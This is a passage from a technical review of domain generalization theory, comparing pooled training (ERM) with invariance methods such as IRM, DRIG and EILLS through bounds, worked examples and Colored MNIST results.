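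A stronger disturbance in training extends this range, but only for disturbances of the same kind. In the table, the second training domain has a disturbance with mean zero and variance 100. The disturbance either affects only $X$ or enters the noise of both $X$ and $Y$, as it would if the hidden factor shifted. The last three columns give the mean squared error in test domains with no disturbance and with each kind of disturbance at variance 100.

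| Predictor | Slope | No disturbance | $X$ only | $X$ and $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no disturbance in training | 2.50 | 0.75 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| ERM, training disturbance in $X$ only | 2.01 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
| ERM, training disturbance in $X$ and $Y$ | 2.99 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Causal rule | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 101.0 |

After training on domains that differ by a wide shift, ERM is barely affected by the same shift at test time. Under the other shift, it does about four times worse than if the training domains had not differed. As in the earlier regressions, the KL divergence between the training domains doesn't distinguish the two cases. With normal noise, it is about 64 in one direction and 2 in the other for both kinds of disturbance.

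*Anchor regression*, an earlier method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, is the special case of DRIG in which only the means of the noise differ between domains. It adds a penalty on each domain's average error to the pooled squared loss. In Shen and colleagues' example, the disturbance has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, so most of its mean square comes from the variance, which anchor regression can't use. With $\kappa=5$, anchor regression gives a slope of 2.24 and DRIG gives 2.12. For the disturbances in the table, which have mean zero, anchor regression gives the same slopes as ERM.

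### Mixtures of the training domains

A guarantee can also cover test domains that are weighted combinations of the training domains, without needing a causal model. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) requires the weights to sum to 1 and sets a lower limit on each. If the limit forces all the weights to be equal, minimising the worst-case error is the same as ERM. If the limit is zero, the learner minimises the error in the worst training domain. Negative weights extend the guarantee beyond the training domains, and as the limit goes to minus infinity, the solution converges to the causal one under certain conditions on how the domains differ.

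Such an extrapolation may have to go far beyond the training domains, as in the original coloured digits, where the flip rates are 10% and 20% in training and 90% in the test domain. Since $-7\times10\%+8\times20\%=90\%$, the test domain is a combination of the training domains with weights of −7 and 8. If the training flip rates were 10% and 50%, weights of −1 and 2 would be enough. The wider spread would also help ERM by raising the average flip rate from 15% to 30%. Colour would then match the label in 70% of the pooled training examples, less often than shape does.

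ERM gives equal weight to every domain, so its guarantee for other mixtures of the domains is weak. For example, an average error of 2% over five domains allows an error of 10% in one of them. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, a later paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), is more favourable to ERM. It describes a game in which an opponent keeps presenting new reweightings of a fixed set of domains and the learner updates its predictor after each one. ERM, possibly with some added noise, has the best worst-case performance in this game, whether the reweightings fall inside or outside the range of the training domains. The result compares ERM with other learners facing the same opponent, and it doesn't imply that ERM finds an invariant predictor.

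### How many domains a learner needs

In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) argue that benchmarks have too few domains. They prove a lower bound that limits what any learning method can achieve in the worst case.

Their hard case is like a panel of annotators labelling $k$ possible inputs. Each domain is an annotator who always gives the same input the same label, but different annotators may disagree. Even unlimited data from one annotator provide only one opinion per input, so finding the majority opinion takes many annotators. If 55% of all annotators would call a sentence positive, a vote among 9 finds the majority opinion 62% of the time, and a vote among 101 finds it 84% of the time.

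Let $m$ be the smallest margin between the shares of annotators on the two sides, which is 0.1 for a 55:45 split. The number of training domains $E$ must be at least $V$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the set of classifiers, and $V$ must be at least $k$. Wang and colleagues then state that with unlimited data from each domain, the excess error of even the best method is at least

$$c\,\min\Big\{\frac{k-1}{Em},\ \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{E}}\Big\}$$

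in the worst case, where $c$ is a constant. They conclude that reaching a small excess error $\epsilon$ takes a number of domains that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$.

The formula is Massart and Nédélec's bound for a single distribution, with domains in place of examples. This substitution is correct if each domain reveals the label of only one input, but Wang and colleagues describe domains that all cover the same $k$ inputs. For such domains the formula is too strong. If $m=1$, all annotators agree, so one domain with unlimited data reveals every label and the excess error is zero, while the formula gives a positive number. When margins can be arbitrarily small, a weaker bound of order $1/\sqrt E$ holds for every $k$. The main conclusion that about $1/\epsilon^2$ domains are needed in the worst case therefore still holds.

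The bound is on the distance to the best classifier for the mixture of all domains, which is ERM's target and need not be invariant. In the hard case, the labels differ between domains unless $m=1$, so there is no invariant relation to find.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of coloured digits with many training domains, drawing each domain's flip rate at random between 0% and 100%. The test domain had a flip rate of 50%, so colour doesn't help predict the label there. Shape alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The table gives test-domain accuracy when they chose the settings using data from the training domains.

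| Training domains | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 71.4% | 59.1% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Accuracy also rose with the number of domains for most of the other seven methods tested, and it rose on digits rotated by random angles. The methods were not tuned, so IRM's lower scores are weak evidence of what it could achieve.

ERM's improvement can be explained without the lower bound. The average of many random flip rates is close to 50%, so colour becomes uninformative in the pooled data. The best classifier on that data follows shape whenever the average flip rate is between 25% and 75%, which happens 92% of the time with four domains. The remaining gains probably come partly from the amount of data, since each domain adds 7,000 examples and the pool grows from 28,000 to 1.3 million. The design also suits ERM because the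 test domain is at the centre of the training range, and a test flip rate of 90% would have been harder.

The lower bound doesn't explain why ERM can succeed with few domains. The seven DomainBed datasets have between three and six domains each. One of them, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, ERM's average accuracy was 85.7%. On rotated digits, with five training angles, it was 98.0%. These results don't contradict the bound, because it describes the worst case. It requires at least as many domains as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is far above six for a large neural network. Because the bound is worst-case, it also can't explain why methods fail on a particular dataset, although Wang and colleagues use it to explain the failures on coloured digits with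 two training domains. In PACS, the features that identify a dog probably change much less from style to style than the annotators' opinions do in the hard case.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give a measure that accounts for such differences. They fix an error threshold, such as 30%, and ask for a predictor whose error stays below it in nearly every domain of a population. The number of training domains needed depends on the *domain shattering dimension* $d$. This is the size of the largest set of domains for which, however the set is split in two, some available predictor has error clearly below the threshold on one side and above it on the other.

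With $E$ training domains and enough data from each, the method exceeds the threshold in at most a fraction of order $(d\log^2E)/E$ of unseen domains. A nearly matching lower bound holds for a slightly larger family of domains. If all domains are similar enough, $d$ is 1 and few training domains are needed. The dimension $d$ is never much larger than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, so a set of predictors that can be learned in one domain can also be learned across many.

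Their method minimises the error in the worst training domain. ERM can fail at this, as they show with two predictors. One has an error of 30% in every domain. The other has no error in half of the domains and an error of 50% in the rest, for an average of 25%. ERM chooses the second because its average error is lower, and more domains or more data make that choice more certain.

### How much a general method can gain over pooled training

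Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, ask whether any method could do much better than ERM. Their criterion is the average error over a population of domains, from which both the training and the test domains come at random. With $E$ training domains and $n$ examples in each, they show that ERM's excess error over the best predictor in its class is, for typical classes, at most of order

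$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nE}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt E}.$$

With four domains of 10,000 examples each, the two terms are 0.005 and 0.5, before they are multiplied by a constant that reflects how rich the class is. Quadrupling the number of examples in each domain halves only the first term, which is already small. Quadrupling the number of domains halves both.

They then prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their hard case combines two problems. One has a single domain, so it is ordinary learning from $nE$ examples. In the other, each domain contains only one input, like a hospital that scans the same patient repeatedly. Such a domain supplies only one distinct example however many samples are drawn from it, and knowing the domain labels doesn't help.

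The two bounds have the same rate but different constants. If the complexity of the class falls exactly as one over the square root of the sample size, the upper bound for ERM is at least nine times the lower bound. A better method could therefore reduce the error considerably on every problem without contradicting the theorem.

Gouk and colleagues assume covariate shift throughout, and also study two narrower settings:

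- **Bounded distance.** The distance between any two domains is at most $\sigma$, measured as the largest difference between the averages of any function in a chosen set. ERM's excess error is then at most $\sigma$ plus a term that shrinks with the total number of examples. If two hospitals treat the same two groups of patients, in proportions of 60:40 and 50:50, their distance is at most 0.1. With few domains, the lower bound is about a quarter of $\sigma$.
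- **Bounded density ratio.** No input is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another. An error of 1% in one domain then means an error of at most $\rho$% in any other. If the training error is zero and there is enough data, a single training domain is sufficient.

In both settings, domains that are closer together give a better guarantee, which seems to contradict Zheng and Teng's thesis. When training and test domains come from the same population, a wide spread among the training domains also means that the test domain is likely to be far from them. The spread can help only if the training shifts grow while the test shifts stay the same, which is possible in Shen and colleagues' model.

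The bounded-ratio setting is one explanation for why ERM can do well with few domains, but it doesn't fit PACS. Almost no photograph could be mistaken for a pencil sketch, so the ratio between those domains is practically infinite.

*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, proves a similar upper bound without assuming covariate shift. ERM therefore approaches the predictor with the lowest average error over the population of domains, whatever kind of shift separates them, even if that predictor relies on a shortcut that works in most of them. Methods such as IRM are designed for test domains unlike that population, such as the digits with reversed colours, which the theorem does not cover.

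The earlier version also has a sounder allowance for chance. The later version includes a high-probability bound whose allowance shrinks as the total number of examples grows, even if they all come from one domain. Suppose a fixed predictor is always right in half of the domains and always wrong in the others. With one training domain and unlimited data, its training error is zero half the time, and the bound would then put its average error near zero, when it is 50%. In the earlier version, the allowance depends on the number of domains. At 95% confidence, that part of the bound alone is 0.44 for 100 domains and 2.2 for four, so the bound guarantees nothing for four domains, because an error rate can't exceed 1. The later version's mistake doesn't affect the comparison between ERM and the best possible method, which uses expected errors.

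A predictor with a low average error can still do badly in some domains, so Li and colleagues also consider how much its error varies across domains. If the average error is 10% and the standard deviation across domains is 5 percentage points, the error is below 32% in at least 95% of domains. If a predictor has the same error in every domain, its worst-case error equals its average error.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, object that bounds of this type treat domains as ordinary examples and ignore how they relate to one another. They measure how far each domain's distribution of learned features departs from the population average, using the mean squared density ratio $C$. For a population of five equally common domains with no features in common, $C$ is 5, and it is close to 1 when the domains are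 nearly identical. They define the invariance of the representation as $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, which is 0.5 for the five separate domains and rises as domains become more similar. This again treats closeness between domains as favourable, but measures it on the features that a model computes, so photographs and sketches could be close even if they have nothing in common as raw images.

### When the label's relation to the input changes

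For some problems, no single classifier is right in every domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies *posterior drift*, where the most likely label for the same input differs between domains. In one example, five people judged a sentence about the appearance of old people. Two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative.

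They compare ERM with a version that also receives information about the domain, such as an annotator's age or other texts by the same reviewer. Unlike IRM, this *domain-informed ERM* uses the information at test time as well as in training. Suppose that the likeliest label always leads the next likeliest by a probability of at least $m$. Suppose also that two random draws of domain information for the same input lead to different best labels with probability at least $\epsilon$. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best informed classifier then has an error at least

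$$\frac{m\,\epsilon}{2}$$

below that of the best classifier that sees only the input.

For example, let two equally large groups of annotators have opposite opinions on 20% of sentences, and let each annotator give the group's opinion 90% of the time. Then $m=0.8$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, so the theorem guarantees a gain of 4 percentage points. The actual gain is 8 points, because on the disputed sentences the pooled labels split evenly and ERM is wrong half the time instead of 10% of the time. ERM's disadvantage grows as the groups disagree on more sentences.

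If one classifier is the best in every domain, the domain information has no value in the limit of flexible models. It can still help a restricted model. Zhu and colleagues tested both situations:

| Task | Domain information | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 5 levels | Annotator's profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Amazon review ratings | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
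| PACS, small DINOv2 image model | Name of the style | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| PACS, large CLIP image model | Name of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The PACS results fit the theory because the gain was largest for small models. The gain for annotators is very large. D3G, another method that used the same profiles, reached only 54.2%, so differences in taste between demographic groups may not explain the whole gain. The gain on Amazon reviews is small, about the same size as the variation between runs of pooled ERM.

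Spurious features also cause posterior drift, because the best use of a background or a colour depends on the domain. A classifier with information about the domain can therefore do better than an invariant one. In Wang, Wu and Zhang's coloured digits, a classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every domain. A classifier given the flip rate $p$ can use colour when $p$ is below 25%, predict the opposite of what colour indicates when $p$ is above 75%, and use shape otherwise. Averaged over all flip rates, it is right 81% of the time. Unlabelled test images are enough to find $p$, because colour and shape agree on a share $0.75-0.5\,p$ of them.

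## What spread does for methods that use domain labels

Domain labels can help in training even if the finished predictor doesn't take them as input, because a learner can fit each domain separately and compare the results. Spread has a proven benefit for methods that do this. If a feature's relation to the label differs between domains, the comparison can reveal the difference, even where pooling the domains would average it out.

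### When a comparison exposes spurious features

Fan and colleagues give a condition for linear regression. Take any set $S$ of features that includes a pooled linear spurious variable, and let $\beta^{(e,S)}$ be the best coefficients in domain $e$ for a predictor that uses only those features. For every such set, there must be two domains $e$ and $e'$ with

$$\beta^{(e,S)}\neq\beta^{(e',S)}.$$

If a set violates this condition, its best coefficients are as stable as the invariant ones, so linear comparisons between the domains cannot rule it out.

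The earlier example, in which $y=z_1+\varepsilon_1$ and $z_2$ is an effect of $y$, shows that ERM benefits from different things. The table gives the best weight on $z_2$ within each of two domains for a predictor that uses both features. All constants are 1 unless a row lists other values.

| What differs | Values | Best weight on $z_2$ in each domain | Does a comparison expose $z_2$? | Pooled weight on $z_2$ |
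|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $z_1$ | −3 and 3 | 0.50 and 0.50 | No | 0.50 |
| Variance of $\varepsilon_2$ | 0.05 and 1.95 | 0.95 and 0.34 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Slope of $z_2$ on $y$ | 1 and 3 | 0.50 and 0.30 | Yes | 0.29 |
| Slope of $z_2$ on $y$ | −1 and 3 | −0.50 and 0.30 | Yes | 0.10 |

In the second row, only a method that uses domain labels benefits from the spread. In the first row, the KL divergence between the domains is 18, but comparing the domains reveals nothing about $z_2$. So for methods that use domain labels too, the divergence is a poor guide to whether the spread helps.

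A change in the spurious relation can also go undetected. In an example from Fan and colleagues, $y$ and the noise in the spurious feature both have variance 1, so least squares on that feature alone gives a coefficient of $s/(s^2+1)$, where $s$ is the feature's slope on $y$. Slopes of 2 and 1/2 both give 0.4, so the feature looks stable across the two domains. But the prediction errors have variance 0.2 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second, so the stricter definition of invariance by Peters and colleagues would still rule the feature out.

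Fan and colleagues build the comparison into an estimator called EILLS, which minimises

$$\frac1E\sum_e\mathbb E\big[(y^e-\beta^\top x^e)^2\big]+\lambda\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq0}\frac1E\sum_e\Big(\mathbb E\big[x_j^e(y^e-\beta^\top x^e)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the pooled error that ERM minimises. The second penalises each feature the predictor uses whose values correlate with the prediction error in at least one domain. The invariant coefficients incur no penalty. A predictor that uses a spurious feature could avoid the penalty in one domain by adjusting its coefficients, but under the condition above it can't do so in all domains at once.

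The invariant coefficients are the unique minimum once $\lambda$ exceeds a threshold. Apart from a constant, this threshold is the squared mean of the domains' biases divided by their variance. In the two-domain example it is roughly

$$\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{s_1-s_2}\right)^2,$$

provided that $s_1s_2$ is not close to 1. Slopes of 1 and 2 give 9, and slopes of 1.4 and 1.6 give 225. With enough data and a large enough $\lambda$, EILLS gives the spurious feature no weight in either case. ERM gives it 0.32 and 0.35. More spread makes the task of EILLS easier, but the answer it converges to stays the same.

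How much spread is enough depends on how strong the shortcut is. Fan and colleagues expect a moderate threshold if 51% of cows stand on grass and 51% of camels stand on sand in one dataset, and both shares are 53% in the other. If the shares were 90% and 89% instead, the threshold would be much higher and the estimator would need more data.

Two domains can be enough for EILLS, but its penalty depends on which features are in use, so the search over feature sets takes a lot of computation. With 70 features there are about $10^{21}$ possible sets. Fan and colleagues use an approximation they can optimise by gradient descent, and test it on a simulated problem with 70 features.

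### Separation and the number of domains

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version where the invariant features may be unknown combinations of the measured ones. The learner has to find a $k$-dimensional invariant subspace of the $d$-dimensional input, and the other $d-k$ dimensions are spurious.

Their measure of spread is the *separation* $\gamma$, which is unrelated to the coefficient $\gamma$ in the earlier regressions. For an input with invariant part $x$, let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between the largest and smallest average of spurious coordinate $j$ across the domains. Then

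$$\gamma=\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\max_j\Delta_j(X_{\rm inv})^2\big]} .$$

Unlike the KL divergence, $\gamma$ ignores differences that leave the spurious features' relation to the invariant ones unchanged.

In their main model, the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, and the spurious features in domain $e$ are $\mu_e Y$ plus noise, where $\mu_e$ is a vector of slopes. With their scaling, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between any two domains in a single coordinate of $\mu_e$. For example, if there is one spurious feature and its slopes in two domains are 1 and 3, then $\gamma=2$.

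If $\mu_e$ is the same in every domain, all domains in this model have the same distribution. Every subspace then passes the invariance test, no matter how much data there is.

If the slopes do vary, what matters is whether they vary in every spurious direction. Zhou and colleagues collect the differences between domains in the matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top .$$

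If $\mathcal F$ has full rank $d-k$, every spurious direction has different slopes in some pair of domains. Only the invariant subspace then passes the test, apart from rare coincidences in which the changes cancel. But $E$ domains give at most $E-1$ independent differences, so full rank requires at least $d-k+1$ domains. With 20 dimensions, 4 of them invariant, it requires at least 17 domains.

An example with two spurious features shows what goes wrong with fewer domains. Suppose their slopes are 1 and 1 in the first domain, and 3 and 2 in the second. Both slopes change, but the first feature minus twice the second has a slope of −1 in both domains, so this combination looks invariant. A third domain with slopes 1 and 2 would show that it isn't, because the combination's slope there is −3. EILLS can work with two domains because it only has to choose among the measured features, not among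 all their combinations.

A large $\gamma$ can still leave some spurious directions poorly exposed. Suppose three domains have slopes $(0,1)$, $(10,1)$ and $(0,1.1)$. Then $\gamma=10$ because of the first feature, and $\mathcal F$ has full rank, but the second feature hardly changes across domains. The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$, which measures the least exposed direction, is about 0.015, compared with $\gamma^2=100$.

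### How much data a given separation requires

When the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\gamma^2$, Zhou and colleagues derive a critical number of examples per domain,

$$n^*=C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

where $C$ depends on the noise and the scaling of the features. The product $k(d-k)$ is the number of parameters needed to specify the subspace. They state that with fewer than $n^*/2$ examples per domain, every estimator has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than $2n^*$, some estimator has a squared error of order $k(d-k)/(nE\gamma^2)$.

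Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data required. For 20 dimensions, 4 of them invariant, and 17 domains, $n^*/C$ is about 4 when $\gamma=1$, 15 when $\gamma=0.5$ and 376 when $\gamma=0.1$. Adding domains without increasing $\gamma$ reduces the number of examples needed from each but leaves the total unchanged.

The lower bound comes from Fano's lemma, applied to candidate subspaces instead of candidate domains. Zhou and colleagues take the KL divergence between the data under two nearby candidates to be proportional to $\gamma^2$, so a small separation makes the candidates hard to distinguish.

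They state this proportionality without deriving it, and it fails in at least one case. With one invariant and one spurious dimension, a single domain is enough to determine the invariant direction, even when $\gamma=0$, because the model fixes the noise variances at 1. So the formula is better read as what is needed to find the subspace by comparing domains than as a limit on every method.

In simulations, the effect goes in the predicted direction. Zhou and colleagues simulated four domains with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and measured the share of the invariant features that a method selected. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20%, the level expected from random selection, to 100%. In a separate comparison, raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. Full rank requires 17 domains, so success with only four depends on the invariant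 features being separate coordinates.

None of these theorems covers ERM, but ERM also improved with diversity in Zhou and colleagues' image experiments. As in the earlier regressions, more separation helps ERM only if it also makes the spurious features less useful on average.

### When the search itself is hard

Even with enough domains and data, finding the invariant subspace may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction, hidden among many measurements, and one extra spurious feature whose slope differs between domains. An exhaustive search succeeds with an amount of data that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Any fast algorithm that succeeded would also solve the problem of finding a hidden predictive direction that involves only a few of the measurements, which Zhou and colleagues assume is intractable.

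The result depends on that assumption. Research on finding hidden groups in random networks motivates the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues say it does not follow directly from known results.

A simple comparison between domains can remove the spurious feature in this construction, because it is a single known coordinate whose covariance with the label changes visibly from one domain to another. The hard part is finding the predictive direction among the remaining measurements. That problem has little to do with spurious correlation and would be just as hard in a single domain, so greater separation between domains doesn't help.

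Many practical problems may be easier. If the invariant features are separate coordinates whose correlations with the label are stable, and the spurious features' correlations clearly vary across domains, the learner can compute each feature's correlation with the label in every domain and discard the features whose correlations vary. The number of examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In Zhou and colleagues' harder simulations, however, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

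### The limits of invariant risk minimisation

IRM also uses the domain labels, but its guarantee depends on the number of domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in their classification model with $d_e$ spurious features, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor if, and in general only if, there are more than $d_e$ training domains. This is the same count as Zhou and colleagues' $d-k+1$.

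With fewer domains, some combination of the spurious features usually has the same best weight in every domain. For example, suppose the label is 1 or −1, and two spurious features, each with variance 1, have means of $(2,1)$ times the label in one domain and $(1,2)$ times the label in the other. Their sum has a mean of 3 times the label in both domains, so it satisfies IRM's constraint exactly.

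This sum alone classifies 98% of the training examples correctly. The invariant feature alone classifies only 84% correctly if its mean is one standard deviation from zero for each label. IRM will therefore use the sum. In a test domain with both means reversed, a classifier based only on the sum would be right 2% of the time.

A larger shift does not solve this problem. Multiplying both mean vectors by 100 raises the KL divergence between the domains from 1 to 10,000, but the sum still has the same relation to the label in both domains. Adding a third domain with means of $(1,1)$ times the label would show that this relation varies, even though that domain is close to the original two.

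For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious features, it can differ from the invariant predictor on fewer than one in $10^{50}$ training inputs, so its IRM penalty is negligible. But in a test domain far from all the training domains, it matches ERM on almost every input. IRM's objective therefore doesn't rule out such a predictor, though the construction doesn't show that training would find it. The failure wouldn't occur if the training domains covered the range of possible test domains, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do well in that case too.

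*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines another weakness of the relaxed version of IRM. The relaxed version's penalty only checks whether multiplying the predictor's output by a constant would reduce the error in some domain, so a predictor can pass this check and still use a spurious feature.

Suppose the label and two features each take the values 1 and −1. The first feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain, and the second disagrees 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. One predictor takes its sign from the first feature, and its output has size 0.96 when the two features agree and 0.29 when they don't. Its penalty is zero in both training domains, and its average squared error across them is 0.32, compared with 0.36 for the invariant predictor, so it does better on the relaxed IRM objective. In a test domain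 where the second feature disagrees with the label 90% of the time, its error rises to 0.76. ERM's error is 0.61 there, and the invariant predictor's is still 0.36.

The original IRM constraint would reject this predictor, because the average label for a given output differs between the two domains. More spread would not make the relaxed penalty reject it, because that penalty is zero whatever the second feature's rate of disagreement. Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, relaxed IRM picks the invariant one only if the average rate is between about 29% and 71%, so its choice, like ERM's, depends on the average rate and not on the distance between the domains.

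### Training on one domain at a time

Xu and colleagues' matrix problem, discussed earlier, shows that a learner can also exploit spread without a penalty term if it takes large steps and each batch comes from a single domain.

In one of their simulated set-ups, the invariant signal has strength 1 and the spurious signal has strength $1+M$ or $1-M$ with equal probability, so the two are equally strong on average. Training starts from a model close to zero. Early on, each step multiplies the invariant part of the model by $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the spurious part by $1+\eta(1\pm M)$.

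With $M=10$ and $\eta=0.05$, one step in each kind of domain multiplies the spurious part by $1.55\times0.55$, or about 0.85. After 100 steps, the spurious part would typically be about 0.0003 of its initial size, while the invariant part would be 130 times its initial size.

The *average* size of the spurious part over many runs would also grow 130-fold, because a few runs draw the strong domain unusually often. Xu and colleagues therefore track the size raised to the power 2/3 in their proof, which gives these rare runs less influence and does shrink on average.

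For small steps, the typical growth of the spurious part per step, on a logarithmic scale, is about

$$\eta\,\mathbb E[\sigma]-\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\sigma^2],$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the spurious signal in a randomly chosen domain. The first term depends on the average signal. The second grows with the spread and favours shrinkage, but it is negligible if $\eta$ is very small. The invariant signal always has strength 1, so its part of the model keeps growing until it reaches the correct size and then stays there.

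The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The spurious signals lie in the same few directions in every domain and are nearly perpendicular to the invariant signal.
- Each batch contains enough measurements to represent its domain accurately.
- The spurious strength never exceeds a bound $M_1$, and its variance divided by one plus the size of its mean is more than $M_2$.
- The step size lies between $24/M_2$ and $1/(64M_1)$.

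Together, the last two assumptions are very restrictive. The range of step sizes is empty unless $M_2$ is more than 1,536 times $M_1$. When the invariant signal has strength 1, the bound $M_1$ must also be above 1,536, because the variance can't exceed $M_1^2$. The step size must then be below about 0.00001, so the theorem's steps are "large" only relative to the amount of variation.

In simulations, much less variation was enough. Xu and colleagues used matrices with 100 rows and columns, 8,000 measurements per batch and a step size of 0.05. The model learned both signals when $M$ was small, but only the invariant one from about $M=5$. The two-step calculation predicts that the spurious part shrinks when $M$ is above 6.4. Just below that value it still grows, but much more slowly than the invariant part, which may explain why the change appeared at a slightly smaller $M$. In a second set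 of runs, with the domains held fixed, the spurious signal disappeared once the step size reached 0.05.

Xu and colleagues prove that stopping early doesn't help when training uses large pooled batches. The model learns the average spurious signal at the same rate as the invariant one, so it is never close to the invariant matrix alone. A third simulation confirmed that pooled training fitted both signals, while training on batches from single domains recovered the invariant one.

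Xu and colleagues suggest that this effect partly explains why invariance methods may be unnecessary in practice. This explanation is plausible when data arrive one source at a time, for example when hospitals take turns updating a shared model. The effect does not explain ERM's results on shuffled data, because the method uses domain labels to order the batches.

Xu and colleagues looked for a weaker version of the same effect in shuffled batches of 80 measurements, which are small enough that some contain more examples from one domain by chance. Training was unstable, and the model stayed far from both the invariant matrix and the pooled solution.

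## Controlled tests on coloured digits and other biased images

If the earlier analysis is right, ERM should respond to the average strength of a spurious relation and not to how much that relation varies between domains. Coloured digits are a good test of this because the experimenter sets the relation between colour and label in each domain.

### How Colored MNIST works

In Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits by Arjovsky and colleagues, 25% of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green to match its noisy label, except in a share of images that have the other colour.

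This share is the *flip rate*, and each domain has its own. At a rate of 0, colour always matches the label. At 0.5 it has no relation to the label, and at 1 it always indicates the wrong label. (Zheng and Teng mistakenly describe a rate of 1 as independence.) The standard rates are 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the test domain, and *GRIT* (2025) still uses them.

In the original experiment, ERM scored 17.1% in the test domain and IRM scored 66.9%. ERM trained on greyscale images scored 73.0%.

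### Zheng and Teng's comparison

Zheng and Teng trained several methods on two versions of the dataset, one with the standard training rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and the other with rates of 0.1 and 0.5. The KL divergence between the training domains is about 0.04 in the first version and 0.37 or 0.51 in the second, depending on the direction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Trained on 0.1 and 0.2, tested at 0.1 | Trained on 0.1 and 0.2, tested at 0.9 | Trained on 0.1 and 0.5, tested at 0.1 | Trained on 0.1 and 0.5, tested at 0.9 |
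|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.6 | 28.3 | 76.3 | 49.5 |
| IRM | 85.2 | 15.2 | 63.8 | 57.4 |
| Greyscale model | 64.6 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.5 |

With the larger shift, ERM's accuracy in the unseen domain rose by 21 points. Zheng and Teng consider its drop from 83.6% to 76.3% at a flip rate of 0.1 more important. A model that uses only shape is about equally accurate at every flip rate, so both changes bring ERM closer to the greyscale model.

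Zheng and Teng ran a small experiment on a tenth of MNIST, with 2,998 training images and 332 test images per domain. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error from 332 images is 2.7 points, so chance can't explain a difference of 21 points. They took all hyperparameters from DomainBed without tuning them, which makes the comparison between methods less reliable than the comparison between datasets.

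IRM's score of 15.2% is especially doubtful because Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% at the same flip rates. The version of IRM in the table also trains the scale $w$, which the standard relaxed method fixes at 1. With the scale fixed, IRM scored 42.8% on the first dataset and 50.1% on the second, but its accuracy was only 58% even at a flip rate of 0.1.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that a large shift explains why ERM matches invariant methods. ERM scored 13 points higher than IRM when the shift was small and 8 points lower when it was large.

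### The best rule for the pooled data

Changing the second rate from 0.2 to 0.5 widens the gap between the domains, but it also raises the average flip rate from 0.15 to 0.30, and only the average affects ERM.

To see why, let $s$ be the label that the shape indicates and $c$ the label that the colour indicates, each written as 1 or −1. Within a domain, the two err independently of each other for a given label. Shape has the same error rate of 25% in both domains, so pooling them only averages the error rates of colour. If $\bar p$ is the average flip rate and both labels are equally common, the log-odds of the label being 1 in the pooled data are

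$$s\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}+c\,\ln\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}.$$

When shape and colour indicate different labels, the best pooled rule follows the feature with the larger weight. The weights are equal when the average $\bar p$ is 0.25, so the rule follows colour when $\bar p$ is below 0.25 and shape when it is between 0.25 and 0.75. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also treats the standard digits as two binary features, and finds that the best pooled predictor is wrong 90% of the time when the test flip rate is 0.9.

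| Average flip rate | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Rule follows | Accuracy at test rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.10 | 1.73 | Colour | 10% |
| 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.39 | Colour | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.85 | Shape | 75% |
| 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.41 | Shape | 75% |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 0 | Shape | 75% |

Zheng and Teng's two datasets fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so an ideal learner's accuracy in the unseen domain would rise from 10% on one to 75% on the other. It would also reach 75% with no spread between the training domains if both had a flip rate of 0.30.

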